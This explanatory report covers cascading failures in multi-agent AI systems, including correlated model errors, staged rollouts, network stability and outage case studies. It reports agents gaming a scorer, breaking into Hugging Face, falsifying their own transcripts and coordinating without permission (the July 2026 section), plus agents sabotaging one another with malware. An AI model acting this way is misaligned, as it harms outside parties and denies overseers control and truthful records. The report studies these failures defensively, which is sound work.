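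The filter also seems to have slowed the claim's spread more than it stopped it. In LangGraph, light checking cut the fitted $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of agents holding the claim from 80% to 18%. But the fitted $\delta$ was zero in the filtered runs, so $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$. Under the model, the claim would have kept spreading if the agents had worked longer.

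### Errors in longer chains

A group of four agents cannot show how far an error would travel in a longer process. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the process. Its main experiments ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a sequence of calculations, each using the previous result. They used one model rather than several independent agents, and simulated faults by changing its prompts.

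The first experiment compared five kinds of fault, with 30 runs of each. When a tool failed, the model worked out the sum itself and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered in 30% of runs. It never recovered from contaminated background information, conflicting results from sub-agents or a step taken too early. Retrying didn't help with these three because the fault was still there on the second attempt. A retry can get past a brief tool failure, but not a false input that the model fails to recognise.

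The pattern was much the same with a more capable model, Opus 4.8, and a smaller one, Haiku 4.5, except that Opus recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs. It also largely held when Chen and colleagues presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, although recovery from tool failures fell to 70% and recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40%.

Chen and colleagues then placed an error in the first stage of chains with three to seven stages. The table leaves out tool failures, which never spread, and averages the results for the other four kinds of fault.

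| Stages in the chain | Average number of later stages corrupted | Highest possible count | Share of the highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 93% |
| 6 | 3.63 | 4 | 91% |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 93% |

Longer chains had more corrupted stages because the error had more stages to reach, but the share corrupted hardly changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of the design, because a calculation that starts from a wrong number will normally produce another wrong number. Three of the four kinds of fault corrupted every stage that could be counted, while the fourth, ambiguous instructions, sometimes corrupted fewer.

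Chen and colleagues added a router, a component that decides how to handle each task, and had a language model run it. In chains of seven stages, the average number of corrupted stages fell from 4.6 to 0.83. But they also gave the router the correct value from the previous stage and let it repair anything that didn't match. In a separate set of runs, the router recovered from 67% of the hidden faults with that value and 8% without it, no better than the ordinary methods. They didn't repeat the seven-stage test without the correct value, but these results strongly suggest that the improvement came from it.

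In the hospital network, the equivalent of the trusted value would be a pharmacist's count of the vials on the shelf. An agent that can check the count will catch a false surplus. A more capable agent that sees only other agents' messages may miss it, because a message offering 4,000 vials doesn't show that the sender has only 400.

### Wasted work and sabotage

The AI Village is a public project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards a common goal. In one episode, an agent invented a contact list that occupied four agents for days. Like the codeword, the invented list is evidence that the error spread between agents, since the others wouldn't all have come up with it independently. If someone had corrected the first agent at once, the others would have had no reason to spend time on the list. This was a small false-output cascade, and it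 didn't break any of the agents.

Agents can also stop one another deliberately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same software with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some then sabotaged the others with malware that copied itself. These failures came from a conflict over a shared resource, so a filter that looks for false claims wouldn't help much.

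### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case began as a security test at OpenAI. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started runs of ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board one of them had set up, and posted over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its live systems.

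Because of a mistake, many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fake a pass, and they believed Hugging Face's systems might hold clues.

OpenAI traces this kind of communication between agents to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service intended for something else. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents were using the service so heavily that it became unavailable, a clear case of overload on a shared tool. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and on 8 July agents set up a new board. These agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

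Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined the new board and exchanged more than a thousand messages. Some agents began to assign work to others, which often passed parts of it on. METR estimates that the most prominent coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. This coordinator had replaced the agent that founded the board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the founder handed over its accumulated work as its computing budget ran down.

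On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next day it found a weakness in the company's systems. After another agent confirmed this and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. By that afternoon about 60% of what agents posted concerned the attack. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

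Participation sometimes made agents fail at their own tasks. Some experiments risked destroying the software an agent needed for its test, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. METR saw some of these volunteers crash or end their own runs while giving the others information. These are the clearest examples in the incident of one agent causing another to fail, though METR doesn't say how many there were.

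No control at OpenAI ended the attack while it was under way. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. The runs belonged to two batches with different starting times, and METR doesn't know why they stopped together. The remaining agents also pursued the attack less, because it had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's staff received an alert about later activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and then stopped the tests and disabled the board. On 25 July they ended all training and use of the main model involved.

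The agents also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full abilities. According to Anderson, it had also deliberately disabled monitoring. The main model was an internal prototype trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but METR did not examine that claim. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

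METR's evidence has limits too. OpenAI requested the investigation, set the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI redacted nothing further that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, which METR judged to be small tests.

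### Spread or shared disposition?

All 700 participants may have behaved alike because they influenced one another, or because they ran on similar models and faced similar tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* summarizes OpenAI's explanation, listing four causes that cover both possibilities. Three of them, seeking reward by cheating, persisting at impossible tasks and communicating without permission, could operate in one agent working alone or in many at once. Only the fourth, agents adopting goals from one another, requires influence between agents.

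A shared disposition explains the agents' urge to cheat at least as well as spread between them does. Anderson, writing before METR published, pointed out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Stopping the board's founder in time would probably have changed little, because other agents had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier. Taking the previous board offline on 5 July hadn't removed the tendency either. The interest in Hugging Face also had a parallel in May, when an agent in a training run searched the company's site for a missing file, using a login that someone had left exposed.

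Similar behaviour has appeared in another company's model. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. These agents could not have learned this from OpenAI's board, which suggests that similar training or situations can produce the behaviour independently.

The attack itself is harder to explain without influence between agents. Hundreds of them changed direction within hours of one post, using login details and methods that others had found. In their recorded reasoning, they also cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue. A method for falsifying the record of an agent's own actions also spread through the board, and about 7% of the agents in METR's transcripts used it. As with the codeword, it's unlikely that so many invented it independently. So the agents were already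 willing to cheat, but they got the target and the methods from one another.

How much the board added is unknown. The figure of over 90% comes from agents that had already stayed on the board for hours, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined it. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group. The obvious experiment is to give the same model the same tasks with and without a board and count how many agents attack an outside company. METR could not run it because it had no access to the main model.

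At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a METR passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. Participation therefore wasn't automatic, but one refusal doesn't show how common refusal would have been among agents that had never seen the board.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its training of models as sub-agents helped make the agents defer to others on the board. If so, this shared disposition raised $\beta$, which in Xie and colleagues' model is the chance that an agent acts on a message. Removing the board lowers $\rho(A)$ by changing which agents can read each other's messages, but it does not change $\beta$, so agents that find another channel will be just as easy to recruit.

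## Shared models and staggered updates

OpenAI's agents ran on similar models, which may be why so many of them were willing to cheat. Cutting the links between agents doesn't prevent such common-cause failures, which can come from a shared model, data source or update. An organisation can instead choose components that fail on different occasions, or stagger changes to copies of the same component.

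### Why more voters may not help

The earlier example of three voting agents had a wrong majority in about 5.8% of cases when half of each agent's errors came from one shared cause. That figure follows from a model like the one in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026). With probability $q$, a shared cause makes all the agents wrong. Otherwise each agent errs independently with probability $p$. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

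$$q + (1-q)\big(3p^2(1-p) + p^3\big).$$

Here $q$ is 0.05 and $p$ is about 0.053, so that each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The table extends the calculation to more agents.

| Agents voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Going from three agents to nine makes a wrong majority about 30 times rarer when errors are independent, but hardly helps with the shared cause, because voting can't correct an answer that every agent gets wrong. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the shared cause slightly differently and finds the same floor of 5%.

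### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

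These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, but the result of a vote also depends on how often both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the combined effect. Models that failed on a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

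Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

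Statisticians often express shared error as an effective number of independent agents,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the actual number and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. Ten agents are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters in the first case and 2.2 in the second. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents on one model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

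Using different models therefore helps somewhat, but the developer's name is a poor guide to which ones to combine. Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a different model from the agent's own, ideally one from another family (a line of related models from one developer). *Hidden Clones* (2026) supports this for models that answer questions about images, whose errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point helps less than using a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two such copies had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24.

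A hospital choosing a second model to check its medicine orders would do better to test the candidates on past orders and pick one that makes mistakes on different orders than the first model does.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. They hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the teams would make different mistakes and a vote among the programs would catch them. The best-known test of this idea appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

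Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and most of the others failed in fewer than one test in a thousand. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Some programmers made the same mistake of forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson saw such mistakes as natural misunderstandings of a difficult problem rather than the result of unclear instructions. They concluded that calculations assuming independent failures overstate the benefit of voting, but not that voting is useless.

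*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using various models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

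Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, drawing the wrong circle around three points, and voting could not correct the error when two of the three programs shared it.

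### Spreading out an update

An update can also make many agents fail at once, but people can choose when it takes effect. They can give it first to a small test group, or use a staged rollout, in which successive groups receive it with a check before each new group. They can also use a random delay, so that each agent waits a random time before installing the update. This is simple and stops 1,000 agents from downloading it at the same moment, but it doesn't include a check.

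Automatic rollback returns agents to the previous version when a metric, such as the share of orders that suppliers reject, crosses a threshold. An organisation can also keep several versions in service for longer, for example by leaving some agents one version behind, so that a fault in the newest doesn't affect every agent.

Suppose the hospitals update their 1,000 agents in groups of 10, 100 and 890, three hours apart. The table compares this with updating all the agents at once and with random delays of up to 12 hours. It shows how many agents have installed a bad update by the time someone detects the fault and stops the rollout.

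| Time until detection | All at once | Random delay up to 12 hours | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,000 | 167 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 1,000 | 333 | 110 |
| 8 hours | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |

If someone detects the fault within two hours, it reaches 10 agents instead of 1,000. If detection takes eight hours, the three groups do worse than the random delay, because the last and largest group has updated by then. The gap between groups should therefore be longer than the usual detection time.

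The cost of waiting becomes clear when the update closes a security hole. The second group stays exposed for three hours and the third for six, which adds up to

$$100 \times 3 + 890 \times 6 = 5{,}640 \text{ agent-hours}.$$

The random delay results in slightly more exposure, about 6,000 agent-hours, while updating all the agents at once results in none. If the hospitals shorten the gaps to half an hour, exposure falls to 940 agent-hours, but a fault that takes two hours to detect will reach all 1,000 agents.

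Whether to stage an urgent fix depends on how likely it is to be faulty. A faulty fix that runs for two hours on all 1,000 agents causes 2,000 agent-hours of failure, compared with 20 if only the test group has it. If 1% of urgent fixes are faulty, staging avoids an average of about 20 agent-hours of failure per fix. Staging is then worthwhile only if an hour of failure does at least roughly 280 times as much harm as an hour of exposure. That might be true when attackers don't yet know about the security hole and a failure would interrupt medicine supplies, but it is much less likely when attackers are already using the hole.

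A test group of ten can also miss a fault that affects only certain agents. If an update breaks the 5% of agents that handle an unusual type of order, a random group of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them. That chance falls to 0.6% for the second group, which has 100 agents, so it is worth checking for faults after that group too.

Staging also limits only which agents install the update. If a buying agent among the ten starts reporting a false surplus, its messages can still mislead the other 19 hospitals, whose software hasn't changed. The hospitals could hold back messages from the test group, or have a person check them, until the group passes.

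### CrowdStrike's update to every customer at once

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to all its customers' Windows computers that were online. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions did not cover small data files like this one, which the software used to look for new threats.

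According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file made the software read a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of about 8.5 million.

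Rollback can fail in the same way among agents. A bad update that stops an agent from receiving instructions also stops it from receiving the instruction to roll back, so the software that carries out the rollback needs to run separately from the agent.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, and it had two large outages within three weeks in 2025. The first began with a change to database permissions that Cloudflare was introducing gradually (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Every five minutes, the database produced a file for recognising automated visitors, which then went to every machine in the network. When a part of the database that had already changed produced the file, it was too large, and the software that read it crashed.

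Because only part of the database had changed, some files were good and others were bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. The main disruption lasted about three hours. The gradual database rollout did not protect the network, because the files still went everywhere at once, and the half-finished change made the cause harder to find. Agents that write files for other agents can create the same problem. Even if only one orchestrator has a new version, its instructions can reach all 49 of its sub-agents within seconds.

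The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent security fix. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how the company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers released the fix gradually, but it did not work with an internal testing tool. They switched that tool off through a different system, which sent the change to the whole network within seconds. The change triggered an old bug and caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

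The need for speed doesn't fully explain this mistake, because the testing tool wasn't in use for customers and the change to it could have waited. Automated alerts appeared within three minutes of the change, so pausing for even five minutes after updating a small first group would probably have prevented most of the damage. Engineers took another 21 minutes to begin reversing the change, and automatic rollback could have shortened that delay. Running two versions of the software also limited the damage, because customers on the newer version, written in another programming language, were unaffected.

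Cloudflare responded with a plan called "fail small", described in *Code Orange* (2025). Configuration changes would be released in stages, as new software already was, first to the company's own staff, then to customers with free accounts and then to larger groups. Each team would define what counted as a successful change, and a failed check would start a rollback automatically. If a file was faulty, the software would fall back on safe default settings instead of crashing. Cloudflare also planned to remove circular dependencies, which had kept some customers from logging in to change their settings during the November outage.

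In February 2026, a change made as part of this plan caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026) that engineers had automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug, the program requested a list of all the addresses customers had brought to Cloudflare, not just the unwanted ones, and began deleting them. It worked through the list in steps, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 address blocks. At that rate, withdrawing all of them would have taken a little over three hours.

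The gradual pace limited the damage, but no automatic check stopped the program. The last addresses were not restored until more than four hours after the engineer stopped it, partly because the program had also deleted customers' settings. Similarly, returning a buying agent to its old version would not cancel the orders it had already placed.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the company had completed the plan. This is Cloudflare's own assessment, and a few months without a similar outage would be weak evidence that the plan worked, since large failures are rare anyway.

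### Knight Capital's mixed versions

Staged updates leave different versions running side by side, which can itself cause a failure. The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had installed new software in stages on the eight servers that sent orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. The new software used a signal that had once activated an old trading function, and the missed server still had that function. When customer orders carrying the signal arrived there, the old function started and kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customer orders were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

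Rolling back the update made Knight's loss worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which left all eight running the old function. The fault arose because the old version responded to a signal whose meaning had changed, but staff treated the new version as the cause.

In the hospital rollout, 110 agents run the new version and 890 run the old one between the third and sixth hours. If every agent were equally likely to message any other, about 20% of messages would pass between versions. Suppose the old version reads "10" as ten vials and the new one reads it as ten boxes. Each group could pass its own tests and still order the wrong amounts from the other. The hospitals therefore need to test the two versions together, give new instructions new names and confirm which version each agent is running. They should also test rolling back to the old version in advance.

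### When someone else runs the model

Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The hospitals may then be unable to control when the model changes. Providers commonly let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always refers to the newest version. If all 1,000 agents use that name, the provider can change them all at once, regardless of the hospitals' own update schedule.

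If the hospitals use a fixed version of the model, they can move 10 agents to a new one first and the rest later. This control is incomplete, because the provider can still change the safety filters around the model or the software that runs it. It is also temporary, because providers retire old versions. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is plenty of time for a staged rollout, but the hospitals can't return to the old version after it is retired. If they move the last group a week before the retirement date, they have one week left to roll back.

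Retirement also pushes many organisations to the same new model within the same few weeks, even if each stages its own change carefully. The hospitals could avoid this by running a model that anyone can download, because nobody could force them to stop using that version. They would have to operate and secure the computers themselves and still replace the model when it became outdated.

A hosted model can also get worse without producing an error message. Conventional software sometimes does this too. In Cloudflare's November outage, an older version of its software kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. This kind of failure is harder to recognise in language models, because a wrong answer can look as fluent as a right one.

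*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's systems that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The faults were hard to trace because they affected different users in different ways.

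Passing a test stage doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour is acceptable either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness before the release.

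Small test groups are especially likely to miss such gradual changes. Suppose ten agents each handle 20 medicine orders an hour, for a total of 400 in two hours, and a new model raises the share of wrong orders from 1% to 2%. The expected number of wrong orders rises from four to eight. A rule that stops the rollout at eight or more would halt about 5% of harmless updates and miss about 45% of updates as bad as this one. A pharmacist would also have to check all 400 orders, because the agents would not report their own mistakes.

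The hospitals could instead keep a fixed set of past orders whose right answers pharmacists have confirmed, and test the model on it every day. This would also reveal changes that the provider hadn't announced. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the hospitals would need to repeat the test several times before blaming an update for a small change. They would also have to keep adding new kinds of orders, because the model could fail on a newly introduced medicine and still get every old order right.

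## Limits on size and connection

A staged rollout limits how many agents receive a faulty update, but not how far those agents' messages travel afterwards. Operators can limit this spread in advance by capping the size of the system and how closely its agents are connected. Discussions of these caps often fail to distinguish between the number of agents, the links per agent, the depth of delegation and the rate of messages or actions.

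### Four separate limits

A cap on the number of agents limits how many a cascade can disable. Delegation can make the number of agents grow quickly. If every agent starts $f$ sub-agents (the fan-out) and delegation goes $d$ levels deep, the last level alone has $f^d$ sub-agents. The table gives the total number of agents, including the orchestrator at the top.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
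|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |

A limit of ten sub-agents per agent still permits more agents at a depth of three than the entire hospital network has. Reducing the depth to two cuts the number permitted by 90%.

Adding sub-agents to a tree doesn't make it safer. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that sub-agents usually work on different parts of a task, so they don't back one another up. If the task needs every part and each sub-agent succeeds 98% of the time, ten sub-agents complete it 82% of the time and a hundred complete it 13% of the time.

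The number of agents in a network is a poor guide to how they are linked. Suppose a thousand agents are split evenly among 20 hospitals. Each hospital's orchestrator exchanges messages with its 49 sub-agents, one of which is a buying agent that also exchanges messages with its 19 counterparts elsewhere. This network has 1,170 links, about 0.2% of the 499,500 possible pairs. The average agent has 2.3 links, but each orchestrator has 49, so the network would meet a limit of ten links per agent on average but exceed a limit of ten for every agent.

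A cap on the rate of messages or actions mainly delays the spread of a fault, which gives operators more time to notice it. Suppose one agent is faulty, and each faulty agent sends one message a minute that misleads one more agent. The number of faulty agents doubles every minute and passes 1,000 after ten minutes. With a cap of one message every five minutes, only four agents are faulty by then. But if nobody notices the fault, it eventually reaches the same agents. The cap also slows corrections unless the operators exempt them.

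### May's criterion

The best-known argument for limiting size and connection comes from ecology. In 1972 Robert May showed mathematically that large, highly connected systems are less stable than simple ones when their parts interact at random. Most ecologists had believed that large, highly connected ecosystems were more stable. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) restates and extends May's result.

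Imagine $n$ components, each of which returns to its normal state at a rate of 1 if nothing else disturbs it. A share $C$ of the possible links between them exists. The strength of each link is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with standard deviation $s$. When $n$ is large, the system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

$$s\sqrt{nC} < 1,$$

and almost certainly doesn't if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

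The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. Each component has about $nC$ incoming links, and a neighbour that is one unit away from normal pushes it up or down by roughly $s$. The combined push is therefore about $s\sqrt{nC}$. If that is more than the component can correct by itself, deviations amplify one another.

The precise proof uses eigenvalues, which here are the rates at which different patterns of deviation grow or fade. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, relates May's result to the circular law, a theorem about large random matrices. Under this law, the eigenvalues from the links fill a disc of radius $s\sqrt{nC}$. Self-correction moves the centre of the disc to $-1$, so every pattern fades only if the radius is less than 1.

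With $s = 0.3$ and $C = 0.1$, a system of 100 components is stable because the left-hand side is 0.95. With 200 components, the left-hand side is 1.34 and the system is unstable. Halving $C$ to 0.05 brings the left-hand side for the larger system back to 0.95, so it is stable.

Both stable systems have ten links per component. At this link strength, a system of any size can have at most $1/s^2$ links per component, or about 11, and remain stable. In May's model, adding components is harmful only if it gives the existing ones more links. The hospitals could grow from 100 agents to 1,000 without becoming less stable if they kept each agent at ten links. Weakening the links helps even more, since halving $s$ allows four times as many links per agent. For instance, a buying agent might change its orders by 5% instead of 10% when another hospital reports a shortage.

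### Networks that are not random

The usual objection to May's limit is that real networks are not assembled at random. Allesina and Tang addressed this by calculating separate limits for different kinds of interaction. The table applies their formulas to large networks with $s = 0.3$.

| How two linked components affect each other | Most links per component |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 11 |
| A rise in one raises the other, which then lowers the first | 84 |
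| In some pairs each raises the other, in the rest each lowers the other | 4 |
| Each always raises the other | 4 |

The second row describes predators and their prey. More prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey, so a disturbance tends to limit itself. Agents can have the same relationship. When a hospital's buying agent orders more, a supplier's agent may raise the price, which reduces the orders.

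Buying agents that hoard a medicine because others are hoarding it belong in the last row. Their pushes all go in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling, so each agent can have at most four links. Linking each hospital's buying agent to the 19 others would far exceed that limit.

Adding structure to a network can make it less stable. In one set of simulations, Allesina and Tang found that predator-prey systems with otherwise random links were usually stable with up to 745 species. The limit fell to 295 when they arranged the same kind of links according to a common model of real food webs, though this was still well above the limit of 109 for systems with no pattern.

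Networks of agents often have hubs, which are another departure from randomness. The ecological review lists a version of May's formula that multiplies $nC$ by a factor for unequal numbers of links. A single hub can destabilize a network even when the average number of links is low. If an orchestrator and its 49 sub-agents reinforce one another's deviations with strength 0.3, the figure that must stay below 1 is $0.3 \times \sqrt{49} = 2.1$. A cap on links should therefore apply to the agent with the most links.

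The hospitals would have to measure $s$ before they could get a usable number from any of these formulas, and $s$ could change with every new model. The formulas also describe small disturbances and smooth responses, whereas a bed agent that stops accepting transfers at a fixed threshold, as in Watts's model, responds all at once.

### When fewer links make failure worse

Links let components share a loss as well as spread disturbances, but May's criterion accounts only for the spread. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that owe one another money. When a loss leaves one bank unable to pay in full, its creditors cover the gap with their spare cash. If they don't have enough, they default as well.

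The outcome depends on whether the loss exceeds all the spare cash in the system,

$$\epsilon^* = n(a - v),$$

where $a$ is each bank's normal return and $v$ is what it owes to depositors and other outside creditors. For losses below $\epsilon^*$, the most stable network is one in which every bank owes money equally to all the others. The least stable is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one neighbour. Above $\epsilon^*$ both are the least stable, and groups of banks with only weak ties between them do better. The result assumes that the debts between banks are large and that the banks are otherwise alike.

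The same rules apply to medicines. Suppose the 20 hospitals owe one another large deliveries of an antibiotic, and each has 50 vials to spare, 1,000 in all. A broken refrigerator then destroys part of one hospital's stock. The table shows how many hospitals cannot deliver in full.

| Vials lost | Ring of 20 | All 20 linked | Two separate groups of ten, all linked within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
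| 600 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Splitting the network protects ten hospitals from the largest loss, but it makes the middle-sized loss much worse, because ten hospitals have only 500 spare vials between them. The choice therefore depends on which losses are likely. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes a similar result, in which no links are best when large shocks are likely and full connection is best when most shocks are small.

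The effect of extra links can also depend on how evenly assets are spread among banks. In the simulations of *On Global Stability of Financial Networks* (2012), extra links made a network less stable when all the banks had equal outside assets, and more stable when their assets were very unequal.

These benefits apply only to faults that agents can divide among themselves. In the fully linked network, a loss of 600 vials at one hospital takes about 29 from each of the other 19. A backlog of requests can also shrink when more agents take a share. But a false stock figure remains just as wrong however many agents read it. The hospitals might therefore allow many links for sharing stock and workload, but few for claims that other agents act on automatically.

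Even when the danger is overload, the best number of links may lie between none and all. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) simulated two networks whose nodes pass their load to their neighbours when it exceeds their capacity. Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from almost none to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of a network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load.

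With still more links, the risk rose again because the other network sent more of its own load across, and because each new link increased the total load the system could hold, which made larger cascades possible. The second effect depends on the assumption that a node's capacity equals its number of links. An agent doesn't gain capacity by gaining a contact, so the rise might be weaker among agents.

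The number of links that was best for one network was not the best for both together. Adding some links reduced the largest cascades within each network, but the largest cascades across the whole system grew. Complete isolation minimised small cascades but made a network's largest ones more likely. If more cascades started in one network than in the other, no single number of links was best for each. A hospital that sets its own limit may therefore increase the risk to the other 19.

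### Tests of different structures

Experiments with AI agents also give some support to moderate limits on connection. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites research in which agents did best with moderately sparse communication, which limited the spread of errors but still let useful information through.

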